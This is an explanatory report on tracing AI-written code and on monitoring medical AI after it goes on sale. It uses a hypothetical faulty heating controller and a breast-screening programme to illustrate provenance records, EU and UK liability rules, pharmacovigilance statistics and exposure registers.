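The recent PHP flaws were older than any of these averages. CBS News' *What to know about the PHP bug* (2026) reports that PHP runs up to 70% of the world's websites. In August 2026, the security firm Calif found the first of two flaws that let an outsider run code on almost any server using the language. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in an audit that OpenAI funded. A Google team, also using AI, found both flaws independently a few weeks later.

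*What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026) traces the mechanism behind one flaw to PHP 5.3, released in 2009, but Daubois has not seen anyone exploit a version that old. TWiT.tv's *Major PHP Vulnerability* (2026) dates the start of the exposure to 2012. In May 2026, Ryan A., another researcher at Calif, had described a separate flaw, found with AI assistance, in code that had been vulnerable since PHP 5.1 (*Finding and Exploiting a 21-Year-Old Vulnerability in PHP*, 2026).

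The timeline of the first flaw in Calif's *A tale of two PHP remote vulnerabilities* (2026) includes a 2020 bug report about the same memory problem and an outside audit that rediscovered it in 2024. The PHP Foundation, which funds work on the language, has acknowledged that a core developer spotted the flaw that year. According to Constantin's *A structural failure* (2026), the security team then spent months unable to agree on a repair because each option had a serious drawback, such as forcing changes to thousands of extensions. If someone had been injured in 2025, the code's history would have helped to show when the flaw was introduced, but only the bug reports, audit files and team messages could have shown who already knew about it. Software makers should keep those records for as long as they keep the code.

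AI audits will probably shorten the time that many flaws remain in software, though not evenly. Calif believed that every major lab had already audited PHP with AI. It credits its success in finding a flaw there to asking questions based on a similar one that one of its researchers, Stefan Esser, had found in 2004. The average age of repaired flaws may rise for a while as auditors clear out the oldest ones.

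### Which question each provenance tool answers

**Version history** records who changed what, and when. Programmers save their work in commits, each of which is a set of changes with an author, a date and a message. Git, the most common system, includes the previous commit's fingerprint in each new one, so a repository (a project's stored code and history) is already a kind of hash chain. But anyone can type any name as the author, and Git doesn't check it unless the project requires signed commits.

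**A software bill of materials** (SBOM) lists a product's components, with their versions and suppliers. The two main formats are CycloneDX and SPDX. An SBOM lets the controller's maker check whether release 3.2 contains the sensor library, but it doesn't record how that library was written or built. It can also be incomplete, because many scanning tools read the list of declared components and miss code that someone copied in by hand.

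**A build attestation** is a signed statement of how a program was built. A build system turns source code into the binary, the file that the device runs. The in-toto project supplies a standard format for the statement, which identifies the binary by its fingerprint and records details such as the commit and the build service. SLSA, a security framework, grades these statements. The first build level requires only that the statement exist. At the second, a hosted build service signs it. At the third, that service also isolates each build so that a project's own scripts can't forge the statement.

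**A public signature log** records who signed a file and when. Sigstore, a free signing service, checks that the signer controls an account such as an email address, issues a certificate that lasts about ten minutes, and enters the signature in a public log. A software maker can search the log for signatures that someone else made in its name. However, the log doesn't contain the software itself, and by 2034 the company that owned the email address may no longer exist.

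**A reproducible build** tests whether the binary matches the source. Two parties compile the same code with the same tools and compare fingerprints of the results. If the fingerprints are identical, nobody needs to trust the build service. In 2024 an attacker hid part of a back door to XZ Utils, a widely used compression program, in the release files, where someone reading only the public version history would have missed it. To repeat a 2027 build in 2034, the maker must have kept its own code, the compiler and every component from 2027.

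None of these tools checks the quality of the code. A careless programmer can still produce a signed, reproducible library that misreads a temperature.

### How programmers mark AI-written code

When coding agents (AI tools that carry out programming tasks largely by themselves) mark their work, they usually do so in a trailer, a line at the end of the commit message. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) describes how agents often use a trailer to list themselves as co-authors. Less often, an agent appears as the main author. Some agents add a line such as "Generated by: Claude", and others leave no mark.

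Many projects now have rules on disclosing AI use. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) found projects that ask contributors to name the tool, explain how much it helped, or add an "Assisted-By" trailer. One project, picoclaw, distinguishes code that AI wrote, code that AI drafted and a person significantly changed, and code that a person mainly wrote. These categories are more useful than a yes-or-no label, but they depend on the contributor's honesty and memory.

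A trailer applies to a whole commit, which may contain hundreds of lines from several contributors. Agent Trace, a draft format that the coding-tool company Cursor published in early 2026, tracks code by line. A trace record can attribute lines 40 to 85 of a file to a particular model, link them to the conversation that produced them, and include a fingerprint of the text so that software can recognise the text if it moves. The format does not specify where tools should store these records.

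CycloneDX and SPDX also support AI or machine-learning bills of materials, which describe the models in a product, including details of their training data and intended use. The hospital's screening software would need one. The heating controller contains no AI, so such a list wouldn't include the assistant that wrote its sensor library. The library's maker could choose to name the assistant in a separate CycloneDX section on how a component was made.

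Nobody knows what share of AI-written code is labelled, because researchers can easily count only the labelled part. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found 48,563 agent commits in 1,219 repositories by searching the author and co-author fields for the names of known agents. It counted every other commit as non-agent, including any unlabelled AI work. *The AI Attribution Paradox* (2025) examined 14,300 commits from 2023 to 2025 and found that most developers acknowledged AI tools in some way, but very few credited them with writing the code. Some developers are vague about AI's role because they fear their peers' reactions. That fear may be exaggerated, since commits that openly credited AI drew only slightly more scrutiny and showed no sign of a backlash.

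Software may be able to guess the author when the label is missing. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) used 33,580 pull requests (proposed code changes) from five agents to train models that recognise each agent's habits, and reports accurate results. But *AgenTag* (2026) points out that earlier work had not established whether software can tell AI-written pull requests from human ones, and that it is unclear whether such models recognise habits or just leftover labels. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses commits with no authorship signature. These methods could be good enough for statistics, but a court should be wary of using one to decide which company's model wrote a particular line.

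Evidence on the security of AI-written code goes out of date quickly. In 2025 the security company Veracode gave more than 100 models 80 coding tasks that each had a safe and an unsafe solution, and 45% of the results contained a known type of vulnerability. Those models are now old, and the figure doesn't measure how often human programmers would make the same mistakes. Estimating the rate for current models would require reliable labels on real code, which is another reason to want them.

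### Where the mark gets lost

Even an honest label can disappear during ordinary work:

- A programmer copies a function from an AI chat window or another project and commits it under their own name.
- A team squashes 20 commits into one to tidy the history. If someone rewrites the message, the trailers go. If they stay, they now cover the human-written lines too.
- A person changes one character or reformats the file, and the standard search for a line's latest author returns that person.
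- A company "vendors" a library by copying its files into its own repository. There the history starts on the day of the copy, with the employee who made it as the apparent author.

A company can prevent most of these losses by keeping the original commits alongside the squashed one, storing the line-level traces in the repository itself, and requiring anyone who copies in outside code to note its source and version. A trace record takes up perhaps a few hundred bytes, so storage cost is no reason to leave it out. The harder task is getting programmers to follow these practices consistently when nothing has gone wrong.

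### From the fire back to a prompt in 2027

In 2033, investigators traced the homeowner's fire to the controller. By early 2034, the engineers who examined the controller suspected its software. The table lists what they needed to trace the fault to its origin.

| What the engineers need to know | Record | How it typically goes missing |
|---|---|---|
| Which release the controller was running | Serial number and update log | The maker logs only the latest release |
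| Which components that release contained | Its SBOM | Each new SBOM overwrites the last |
| Which source code the maker built it from | Signed build attestation | The build service deletes old statements |
| Which commit introduced the fault | Full version history of the library | Someone squashed or re-imported it |
| Which model wrote the line | Trace with the exact model version | The trailer gives only the product's name |
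| What the programmer asked for | Prompt, and the files the assistant read | The trace links to a deleted conversation |
| Who approved the change | Review record with name and time | The project moved to another hosting site |

Suppose every record survives. The controller was running release 3.2, whose software bill of materials lists version 1.4 of the sensor library. The library's history has 1,000 commits between an early version that handles the rare reading safely and version 1.4, which doesn't. To find the change that introduced the fault, the engineers test the commit halfway between them, discard the half that can't contain the change, and repeat. Since 2^10 is 1,024, this takes about ten tests if the old versions still compile.

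They trace the faulty lines to a commit from 11 May 2027 and to one version of the coding assistant. The programmer had asked it to convert the sensor's raw signal into degrees and had attached the first 20 pages of the sensor's manual. Page 31 explains that one value means "sensor fault". Without that page, the assistant wrote code that treated the value as a temperature of −127 degrees, so the controller registered extreme cold and kept the burner on. The review record shows that a colleague approved the 900-line change after four minutes.

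The last two records, the conversation and the code review, change who looks responsible. If the engineers knew only the model version, they might blame the assistant. The prompt shows that the programmer left out the relevant page, although a good assistant might have asked how the sensor signals a fault. The review of 900 lines took four minutes, which suggests that nobody checked them properly.

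### Finding the other products

The same fault is presumably in other houses, so the engineers now have to trace it in the opposite direction, from the library to the products that contain it. Suppose six companies sold controllers containing the library. Its maker can't name them all, because a public package site counts downloads but doesn't record what people build with the code.

Four companies have SBOMs that list the library, and a search by name takes them minutes. The fifth copied the library's files into its own code in 2028 and renamed them, so its SBOM doesn't list the library. Someone has to compare the code, for example by searching for fingerprints of the faulty function, and even that fails if a programmer has since edited the function. The sixth bought a ready-made sensor module whose supplier had used the library, and the company's SBOM lists only the module. It can find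 the fault only if the supplier also kept an SBOM and replies to its email.

Each company then needs to know which releases went into which units, and who owns those units. A controller that connects to the internet can receive a fix or display a warning, but one that a plumber installed without a connection in 2028 may be impossible to find without a sales record. The companies should also check whether their own software already rejects impossible temperatures, because a product can contain a faulty component without being dangerous.

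### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, will legally require part of this tracing. It covers most hardware and software that connects to a device or network, including smart heating controllers. It excludes medical devices, so it won't help the screening patient.

| Duty of the manufacturer | Period or deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
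| Report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, and severe security incidents | Early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72; final report 14 days after a remedy exists, or a month after the notice for incidents | 11 September 2026 |
| Fix vulnerabilities during a support period | At least 5 years, unless people will use the product for less | 11 December 2027 |
| Keep each security update available | 10 years, or the rest of the support period if longer | 11 December 2027 |
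| Draw up an SBOM | Must cover at least the top-level components | 11 December 2027 |
| Keep technical documentation | 10 years from the market date, or the support period if longer | 11 December 2027 |

Under the Act, regulators can fine a manufacturer up to €15 million or 2.5% of its global turnover, whichever is higher (Martin, 2026, *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*). Products on the market before 11 December 2027 are exempt from everything except the reporting duty until someone substantially modifies them. The Act therefore applies in full to the controller, which went on sale in January 2028, but most of it probably does not apply to the 2027 library.

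The support period could matter most to the homeowner's neighbours. If the controller's maker chose the minimum of five years, its duty to repair vulnerabilities ended in January 2033, a year before the engineers found the fault. Five years would be hard to defend, because the Act requires a period that reflects how long people can expect to use the product, and many households keep a heating controller for 15 years. PHP's developers published patches only for versions 8.2 to 8.5, although Daubois says the underlying mechanism is in much older versions too.

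The SBOM rule has two weaknesses for harm that surfaces late. It requires manufacturers to list only top-level components, which is how the sixth company missed the library inside its sensor module. Manufacturers also don't have to publish the list, so victims and outside engineers can't search it. Regulators can ask for it, and they would help by requesting lists from all the makers of a type of product once someone has found a dangerous component.

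More fundamentally, the Act deals with security and defines a vulnerability as a flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. A flaw that makes a library misread a rare but genuine signal may not qualify if no attacker could trigger the error. General product-safety law requires the maker to warn customers and the authorities about a dangerous controller, but it doesn't require an SBOM, so the maker could have to issue a warning without knowing which controller models to include.

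Britain has nothing equivalent yet. In the budget of 28 October 2026, the government promised a consultation in 2027 on insecure technology that will "consider where liability for cyber breaches should sit". Martin calls it the first formal pledge of its kind by a British government. The pledge is one bullet point in a 166-page document, and the government has not explained who will run the consultation or whether it is considering lawsuits, legal duties on software companies or both. One option is to extend the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act, which has set basic security requirements for consumer smart devices since 2024. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, has lobbied against such liability, arguing that it would stifle innovation.

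The British plan could cover losses that the Product Liability Directive does not. Martin cites an estimate that the 2025 cyberattack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover cost the British economy £1.9 billion. Most such losses are purely financial and fall on businesses. If ministers create a right to sue, they will have to decide when it expires. A period of six years from the sale of the software would exclude many claims over flaws as old as those in PHP.

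### Whether it matters that an AI wrote the code

On the homeowner's main claim, the controller's maker is liable for a defective product whether an employee, a contractor or an AI wrote the faulty line. According to the law firm Reed Smith, a breach of the Cyber Resilience Act or a failure to supply security updates can help to establish the defect. The library's maker may also be liable, unless it gave the code away outside any business activity. This rule is sensible because the company that sells the controller can inspect the code and the homeowner can't. Special rules for AI-written code would also give companies a reason to remove the labels that identify it.

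Authorship matters a little more in a negligence claim, where the homeowner has to prove that the firm was careless. Using an AI assistant is hardly careless in itself, but a court will want to know whether the firm reviewed and tested the assistant's output. The four-minute approval of the 900 lines would hurt the firm's defense no matter who wrote them.

A trace matters much more when the companies divide the cost of compensation among themselves. A controller maker that has compensated the homeowner can generally try to recover the money from the library's maker, although the Directive lets the two agree in advance to rule this out when the library's maker is a small firm. The library's maker might then seek money from the provider of the coding assistant, but without a trace it couldn't even show whose model was involved.

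That claim would be difficult even with a complete trace. The assistant is a product because it is software, but the Directive's recitals exclude "the mere source code of software" because it is information, and the provider would argue that it delivered only source code. The firm is more likely to have a claim under its contract, but providers' standard terms usually disclaim responsibility for errors and cap what they will pay. In England, a contract claim over code delivered in May 2027 would also have expired in May 2033, before anyone found the fault. A firm that wants better recourse has to negotiate it when it buys the tool, including a time limit for claims that starts when it discovers the flaw.

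The best reason to record which model wrote a piece of code is to find the same mistake in other code by that model. A programmer with a bad habit repeats it in a few projects, but a popular assistant that tends to treat fault signals as temperatures may repeat that mistake at thousands of firms within a month. If code-hosting sites held 200,000 commits marked with the same model version, and 3,000 of them contained code that reads hardware sensors, engineers could check those 3,000 first.

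Engineers can search directly for a faulty pattern, whoever wrote it, but labels on AI-written code can help them find the same misunderstanding where it is written differently. Labels can also help them decide where to start an audit, even if AI auditors soon make it practical to examine everything. Human code has related flaws too. After finding its first route into PHP, Calif found two better ones, and the repair of one flaw changed 390 files. A label needs to include the exact model version to be of much use, because if AI writes nearly all new code, a trailer that reads only "AI-generated" will hardly narrow the search.

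## Detecting harm that shows only across many people

One house fire was enough to send engineers looking for the faulty sensor library. The 500 extra missed cancers in the screening example wouldn't prompt a similar search, because each of the 2,500 missed cancers looks ordinary, and radiologists working without the AI would have missed 2,000 anyway. Rerunning the old model wouldn't show which tumours the radiologists would have caught alone.

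A single case may not show that the software made a mistake. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a device that tells a patient he has an 80% chance of a disease he turns out not to have. The prediction could still be correct, since one in five such patients should be healthy. If the device gives the same 80% to 100 patients and only 30 are ill, its predictions are clearly too high, but only someone with all 100 results can see that.

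### How drug regulators look for side effects

Drug regulators have long had this problem, because a heart attack caused by a pill looks like any other heart attack. Pharmacovigilance, the detection and assessment of harms from drugs already on sale, usually begins with spontaneous reports from doctors, patients and manufacturers who suspect a link. Britain set up its Yellow Card scheme for such reports in 1964, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe limb defects in thousands of babies. Such reporting costs little and covers every drug, but people report only a small share of side effects, and mostly the ones that seem odd to them.

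Analysts then search the reports for signals, which are combinations of a drug and a harm that appear more often than expected. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lists the signals it is investigating in *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks*, but a drug's appearance there doesn't mean that it caused the harm.

To test a signal, researchers need data collected whether or not anyone suspected harm. In active surveillance, they use health records or insurance claims to compare people who took a drug with similar people who didn't. A registry follows everyone who received a particular treatment. In 2007, for example, Australia's joint replacement registry showed that surgeons were replacing one type of metal hip, the ASR, unusually often. Its maker recalled it worldwide in 2010, after about 93,000 people had received one. Depending on what the data show, a regulator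 can add a warning, restrict who may use the product or take it off the market.

### Calculating a signal

Suppose a regulator has 10,300 reports about AI systems that read X-rays. Of these, 300 concern one model version, and 30 of the 300 describe missed fractures. The other 10,000 reports concern all other systems, and 200 of them describe missed fractures. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) compares the two shares:

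**PRR = (30 / 300) / (200 / 10,000) = 0.10 / 0.02 = 5**

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 3.5 to 7.2, so chance is an unlikely explanation. By a common rule of thumb, a ratio warrants investigation when it is at least 2, there are at least three cases, and the chi-squared statistic, a standard test of chance, is at least 4. Here the statistic is about 85.

This does not prove that the version misses five times as many fractures as its rivals, or even that it misses more. The reports don't include how many X-rays each system read. Hospitals may use this version mainly in emergency departments, where there are more fractures to miss. A news story may have prompted people to report, or two doctors may have reported the same patient.

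The ratio also depends on complaints that have nothing to do with fractures. Suppose the version often crashed, drawing 1,200 complaints about crashes besides the 300 reports. Missed fractures would then make up 30 of 1,500 reports, or 2%, and the ratio would be 1. If the provider had fixed the crashes before launch, the ratio would be 5, although the software would miss the same fractures. The regulator should therefore read the 30 reports, remove duplicates, and ask hospitals how many X-rays the version analyzed and how many fractures it missed.

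### Eight patients with a rare cancer

Doctors can sometimes detect a delayed harm from very few patients. In the late 1960s, doctors in Boston saw several young women with clear-cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina, a cancer almost unknown at their age. Herbst, Ulfelder and Poskanzer investigated eight cases in *Adenocarcinoma of the Vagina* (1971). For each patient they chose four controls, women without the cancer born in the same hospital within five days of her. They then asked the mothers of both groups about their pregnancies.

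Seven of the eight patients' mothers had taken diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic hormone that doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriage. None of the 32 other mothers had. If the drug had nothing to do with the cancer, the exposed daughter in each group of one patient and four others would have a one-in-five chance of being the patient. The chance of this happening in all seven groups is (1/5)^7, or about 1 in 78,000. The patients' mothers were also more likely to have had bleeding or earlier miscarriages, so the troubled pregnancies could have explained the cancers, but later studies confirmed the link with the drug. The FDA advised doctors later in 1971 not to use DES in pregnancy.

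Later estimates put the risk at about one in 1,000 exposed daughters, so a study that followed a few hundred of them might well have found no cases. The researchers needed only 40 families because they started with the patients. This worked because the cancer was so rare that eight cases stood out, and because families and doctors could still establish who had taken the drug some twenty years earlier. They often couldn't establish which company had made it, so some American courts later divided liability by market share. Harm to the screening patient is harder to detect because breast cancer is common and she may never have known that software read her scan.

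### Why common outcomes need many more people

To find out whether AI has raised the rate of missed cancers from 2.0 to 2.5 per 1,000, researchers need to compare two large groups. The standard formula for the number of people in each is

**n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²**

where p₁ is 0.0025 and p₂ is 0.0020. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The answer is about 141,000 people in each group.

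A clinic that reads 10,000 scans a year would take 14 years to fill one of the groups. The national programme, with a million scans a year, could fill both in under four months, although it would still have to wait for the missed tumours to appear. But this works only if half the scans are read without AI. If every clinic starts using AI on the same day, researchers can compare the results only with earlier years, when the X-ray machines, the radiologists and the women were different. A programme can easily avoid this by introducing the AI in half its regions first. Comparing regions takes somewhat more people than comparing individuals, but a national programme screens enough people to do it.

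Spontaneous reports are very unlikely to reveal the difference. Even if doctors reported every missed cancer, reports would rise by a quarter, far short of the doubling in the rule of thumb. Drug regulators have had similar trouble detecting when a drug makes a common illness more likely. The painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) was sold in the United States for five years before its maker withdrew it in 2004, after a trial found that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Few doctors would have suspected a painkiller when an older patient had a heart attack.

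Real screening data are also messier than the example, because programmes usually count interval cancers, some of which weren't visible on the scan. Doctors diagnose these cancers between screening rounds, or soon after the last one, in women whose scans seemed normal. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-read the scans of 119 women with interval cancers in a Swiss programme and found that only 37 (31%) showed signs a radiologist could have seen. If the same share applied to the invented programme without AI, researchers who could count only interval cancers would be comparing rates of about 6.9 and 6.4 per 1,000, and would need about 417,000 women in each group. They can reduce that number by having radiologists re-read the old scans without knowing which ones the AI had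 read.

### What long follow-up of medical AI has found

The best trial evidence so far is reassuring. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main results of MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI between April 2021 and December 2022. Without AI, two radiologists read each scan. With AI, the software's output determined whether one or two radiologists read each scan, and the software helped them spot suspicious areas. The investigators counted interval cancers, including those that appeared within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The group sizes come from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

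| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers at stage T2 or above (generally over 2 cm) | 38 | 48 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval-cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The investigators had decided in advance to accept the AI as no worse if the upper end of that interval stayed below 1.20, which it narrowly did. The AI most likely did no harm and perhaps some good. But the data are compatible with an 18% increase, which would mean about 320 more interval cancers per million women. A trial with groups of this size would have had only about a 40% chance of detecting the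 difference in the invented programme.

Two years of follow-up is also short for harms that surface late. The hypothetical patient found her lump more than five years after her last scan, so a trial with the same follow-up period would not have counted her cancer.

A result for one version also doesn't automatically apply to the next. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that MASAI used version 1.7 of a mammography program called Transpara, and compares that version with version 2.1. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had caught, up from 87.1%, but the share for interval cancers stayed at about 45%. An upgrade can therefore improve one measure without changing the one that matters most for missed cancers, so follow-up studies should count results for each version separately.

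AI may also harm patients whose examinations didn't involve it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of cases before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards. Doctors may have lost some skill by relying on the software, although other things may also have changed between the two periods. If reliance on AI did cause the decline, the affected patients would have no record of an AI decision, so an investigator would need to know when each clinic started using the software.

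### How well device databases capture AI failures

The FDA's main collection of medical device reports is the Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) database. Babic and colleagues searched it for 823 AI devices and found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Fewer than five devices accounted for over 98% of them, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. Most of the 943 reports came from two products, a machine that identifies bacteria and a blood-sugar monitor. These counts don't show that the two are dangerous, because their makers may simply report more conscientiously and the database doesn't record how often anyone uses a device.

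None of the reports gave the location of the event, 73% didn't show whether the reporter was a health professional, and 32% had no date. The categories could also be misleading. Both reports marked "death" described deaths that the reporters did not attribute to the device. In another report, a heart scan was wrongly read as clear, and the manufacturer traced the error to an analyst rather than the software.

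The more serious gap is the problems that never reach the database. The rules cover deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause them, reported one event at a time. A model that has become slightly worse for one group of patients fits none of these categories. Doctors may ignore a program they find useless, and Babic and colleagues point out that nobody then has a reason to file a report.

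Recalls confirm that the databases miss many problems. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them, and 22 of those appeared neither in MAUDE nor in the safety notices of 18 European countries. Some of the 22 may have been overlooked because the researchers had to match devices by name. Recalls were more common among devices without a clinical performance study (7.8%) than among those with one (2.6%).

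Half the recalls came within 458 days of authorisation, but many of the devices were too new in 2024 for slower problems to have surfaced. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found reported adverse events for only 5.2% of devices cleared up to July 2023, which is weak evidence of safety given how the reports come about.

### What providers and hospitals have to monitor and report

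| Rule | Main duty | Deadline for reports |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 72 | Provider of a high-risk system collects and analyses data on its performance throughout its lifetime | None |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider reports serious incidents to the authorities | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for widespread infringements or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Manufacturer monitors its devices, and reports serious incidents and significant upward trends in lesser ones | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a serious public health threat |
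| FDA device reporting rules | Manufacturer reports deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions | 30 days; 5 working days if urgent action is needed |
| British post-market rules, in force since June 2025 | Manufacturer monitors its devices, and reports serious incidents and trends to the medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a serious public health threat |

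Lawyers disagree about when the AI Act's monitoring and incident-reporting duties, in Articles 72 and 73, begin. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amended text, which postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter, so on the plain wording they have applied since 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* gives the same reading for AI in regulated products. The Latvian central bank's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* instead says that incident reporting starts with the postponed logging duties, on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 depending on the system.

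The later dates make some practical sense because the article that defines high-risk systems and the requirements that providers are supposed to monitor are also postponed. A careful provider would start now, but victims shouldn't count on finding monitoring data from before the later dates. The European Union has also dropped its plan for a binding monitoring-plan template, and the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a voluntary one. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) provides a draft template for incident reports.

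For AI medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, so a missed cancer falls under the medical-device rules instead. Article 73 also says that after a serious incident, the provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect the search for causes. This rule would help later investigators in any field.

In March 2026, the US FDA started a new Adverse Event Monitoring System to replace databases it called "outdated and fragmented" (CIDRAP, *FDA announces AEMS, new adverse-event database to replace VAERS*). The system started with drugs and vaccines, with medical devices due to follow in May. Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) notes that it does not change what companies have to submit. The new system will therefore make the reports easier to search but will not add the missing facts.

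The FDA has so far handled continuous monitoring mostly through guidance. Its January 2025 draft states that manufacturers "should have a postmarket performance monitoring plan", according to *From Bench to Bedside*, and MedTech Dive reports that the agency's device centre plans to issue a final version. The FDA has also asked for advice on what should trigger closer monitoring, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices*. Manufacturers can agree on planned model updates with the FDA in advance and then make them without a new application, as Ballard Spahr (2025) explains. This gets improvements to patients sooner, but it also means the list of FDA authorisations doesn't show which version a patient encountered.

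A unique device identifier (UDI), a code that identifies a product and, for software, its version, can help with that. EU rules require a new product code when a change affects the software's performance, safety or intended use. Smaller revisions change only the version part of the identifier. EU law obliges hospitals to store the identifiers only of certain high-risk implants, such as artificial hips, so a hospital may not know which software analyzed a patient's mammogram in 2027.

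The incident-reporting duties all start only when somebody suspects a particular event, and the 500 extra cancers might never lead anyone to suspect one. Article 72 and the rules on trends are better suited to this problem, but a provider can analyse only the data it gets. Article 72 refers to data that hospitals "may" provide. A provider that sold a screening system in 2027 won't learn who had cancer in 2032 unless someone tells it, and the start-up in the example had dissolved by then.

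### Algorithmovigilance and incident databases

In 2021 the medical informatics researcher Peter Embi proposed "algorithmovigilance", the systematic monitoring of medical algorithms for harmful effects, on the model of pharmacovigilance. The idea is sound, but AI systems are harder to monitor than drugs. A tablet contains the same molecule in every hospital, and a prescription shows who took it. An AI system may change every month, and hospitals may set different warning thresholds for it. It can also become less accurate without changing, if the patients or X-ray machines change.

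Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers report every three months on significant changes to a model's training data or the conditions in which hospitals use it. Manufacturers would also check whether similar patients get similar results. These reports would explain many problems that MAUDE can't, and the extra work seems modest for a company that already monitors its product. But manufacturers would be reporting on themselves, and the reports still wouldn't show what happened to patients years later.

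Public collections such as the AI Incident Database can alert a hospital to a type of failure that someone has already noticed elsewhere, and help researchers study how AI goes wrong. The database relies heavily on news stories, and while journalists can report that a chatbot invented a bribery scandal, they can't report a rise in missed cancers that nobody has measured. These collections also don't count how often people used each system without trouble, so they aren't a sound basis for comparing the safety of two products. Even with more reports and better categories, they wouldn't reveal the 500 missed cancers without a list of who was exposed.

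### What an exposure register should contain

An exposure register lists who was affected by which model version, when, and how to reach them. It is much smaller than an archive of decision records, which it points to for the details of each case. The patient's entry might look like this:

| Field | Example | Why it is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Person | A code linked to her national patient number | Finds her after a move or change of name, and links her scan to the cancer registry |
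| System and exact version | The screening model's release of March 2027, with its UDI | Groups everyone who encountered the same fault |
| Date and place | March 2027, with the name of the clinic | Separates a faulty model from a faulty X-ray machine |
| How the clinic used it | As an aid to one radiologist, warning threshold 60 | Shows whether the harm depends on the settings |
| Decision record | A pointer to the archive | Lets an investigator examine her case |
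| Contact | The screening programme's current address list, and her doctor | Avoids relying on an address from 2027 |
| Notices | Date, wording and any reply | Shows what she knew and when |

The register should also include women whose scans radiologists read without AI, as a comparison group. It should record when each clinic first used the software, in case doctors' own skills change. At 300 bytes per entry, recording a million scans a year for 25 years would take 7.5 gigabytes.

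Every year, analysts would link the coded entries to the national cancer registry and count the cancers for each version. Because the hospital and the provider are possible defendants, the screening programme or a public health agency should hold the register and give the provider only the totals.

Similar registers would suit other AI systems that shape serious decisions, but registering every chatbot conversation would be excessive. For the heating controller, sales and update records serve much the same purpose. The pension company already knows its customers, and it needn't wait until 2047 to look for harm, because each customer's loss occurred in full on the day of the transfer. An auditor could take 200 transfers from 2027 and calculate in 2028 what each customer gave up. Britain's financial regulator did something similar for steelworkers who had left the British Steel pension scheme.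 It found that nearly half of the advice it reviewed was unsuitable, and in 2022, when many of the workers were still years from retirement, it ordered a compensation scheme.

### When to tell people

The right moment to warn people depends on how serious the harm is, how likely it is, and whether they can do anything about it. The maker of the heating controller should warn owners as soon as it has credible evidence of the fault, because a fire can kill and switching off a burner is a minor inconvenience. The pension company can take a few weeks to calculate each customer's loss and put the figure in the letter.

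Screening is harder, because a false alarm also does harm. Women who receive a letter may spend months worrying, have biopsies they don't need, or lose faith in screening, and the extra appointments delay other patients. Officials can also get the numbers wrong. In May 2018 England's health secretary announced that about 450,000 women might have missed an invitation to their last breast screening, and that up to 270 might have had their lives shortened. Officials later cut the estimate of missed invitations by more than half.

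If the invented programme wrote to all one million women, only one in 400 letters would reach someone with a missed cancer. It could instead start by having a newer model re-read the stored images. Suppose the model flags 20,000 scans, radiologists review those and invite 4,000 women for tests, and 1,000 of them turn out to have cancer. One in four invitations would then lead to a diagnosis. But this would leave 1,500 of the 2,500 missed cancers undetected, so the programme should also publish the problem and let any woman ask for a second reading. It should set a deadline for the review, because tumours keep growing in the meantime.

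At present, a warning may not reach patients. In Europe, a manufacturer sends its field safety notice to the hospitals and other users of the device, and patients depend on the hospital to pass it on. A law that requires an exposure register should therefore also specify who must write to patients and who pays for the letters.

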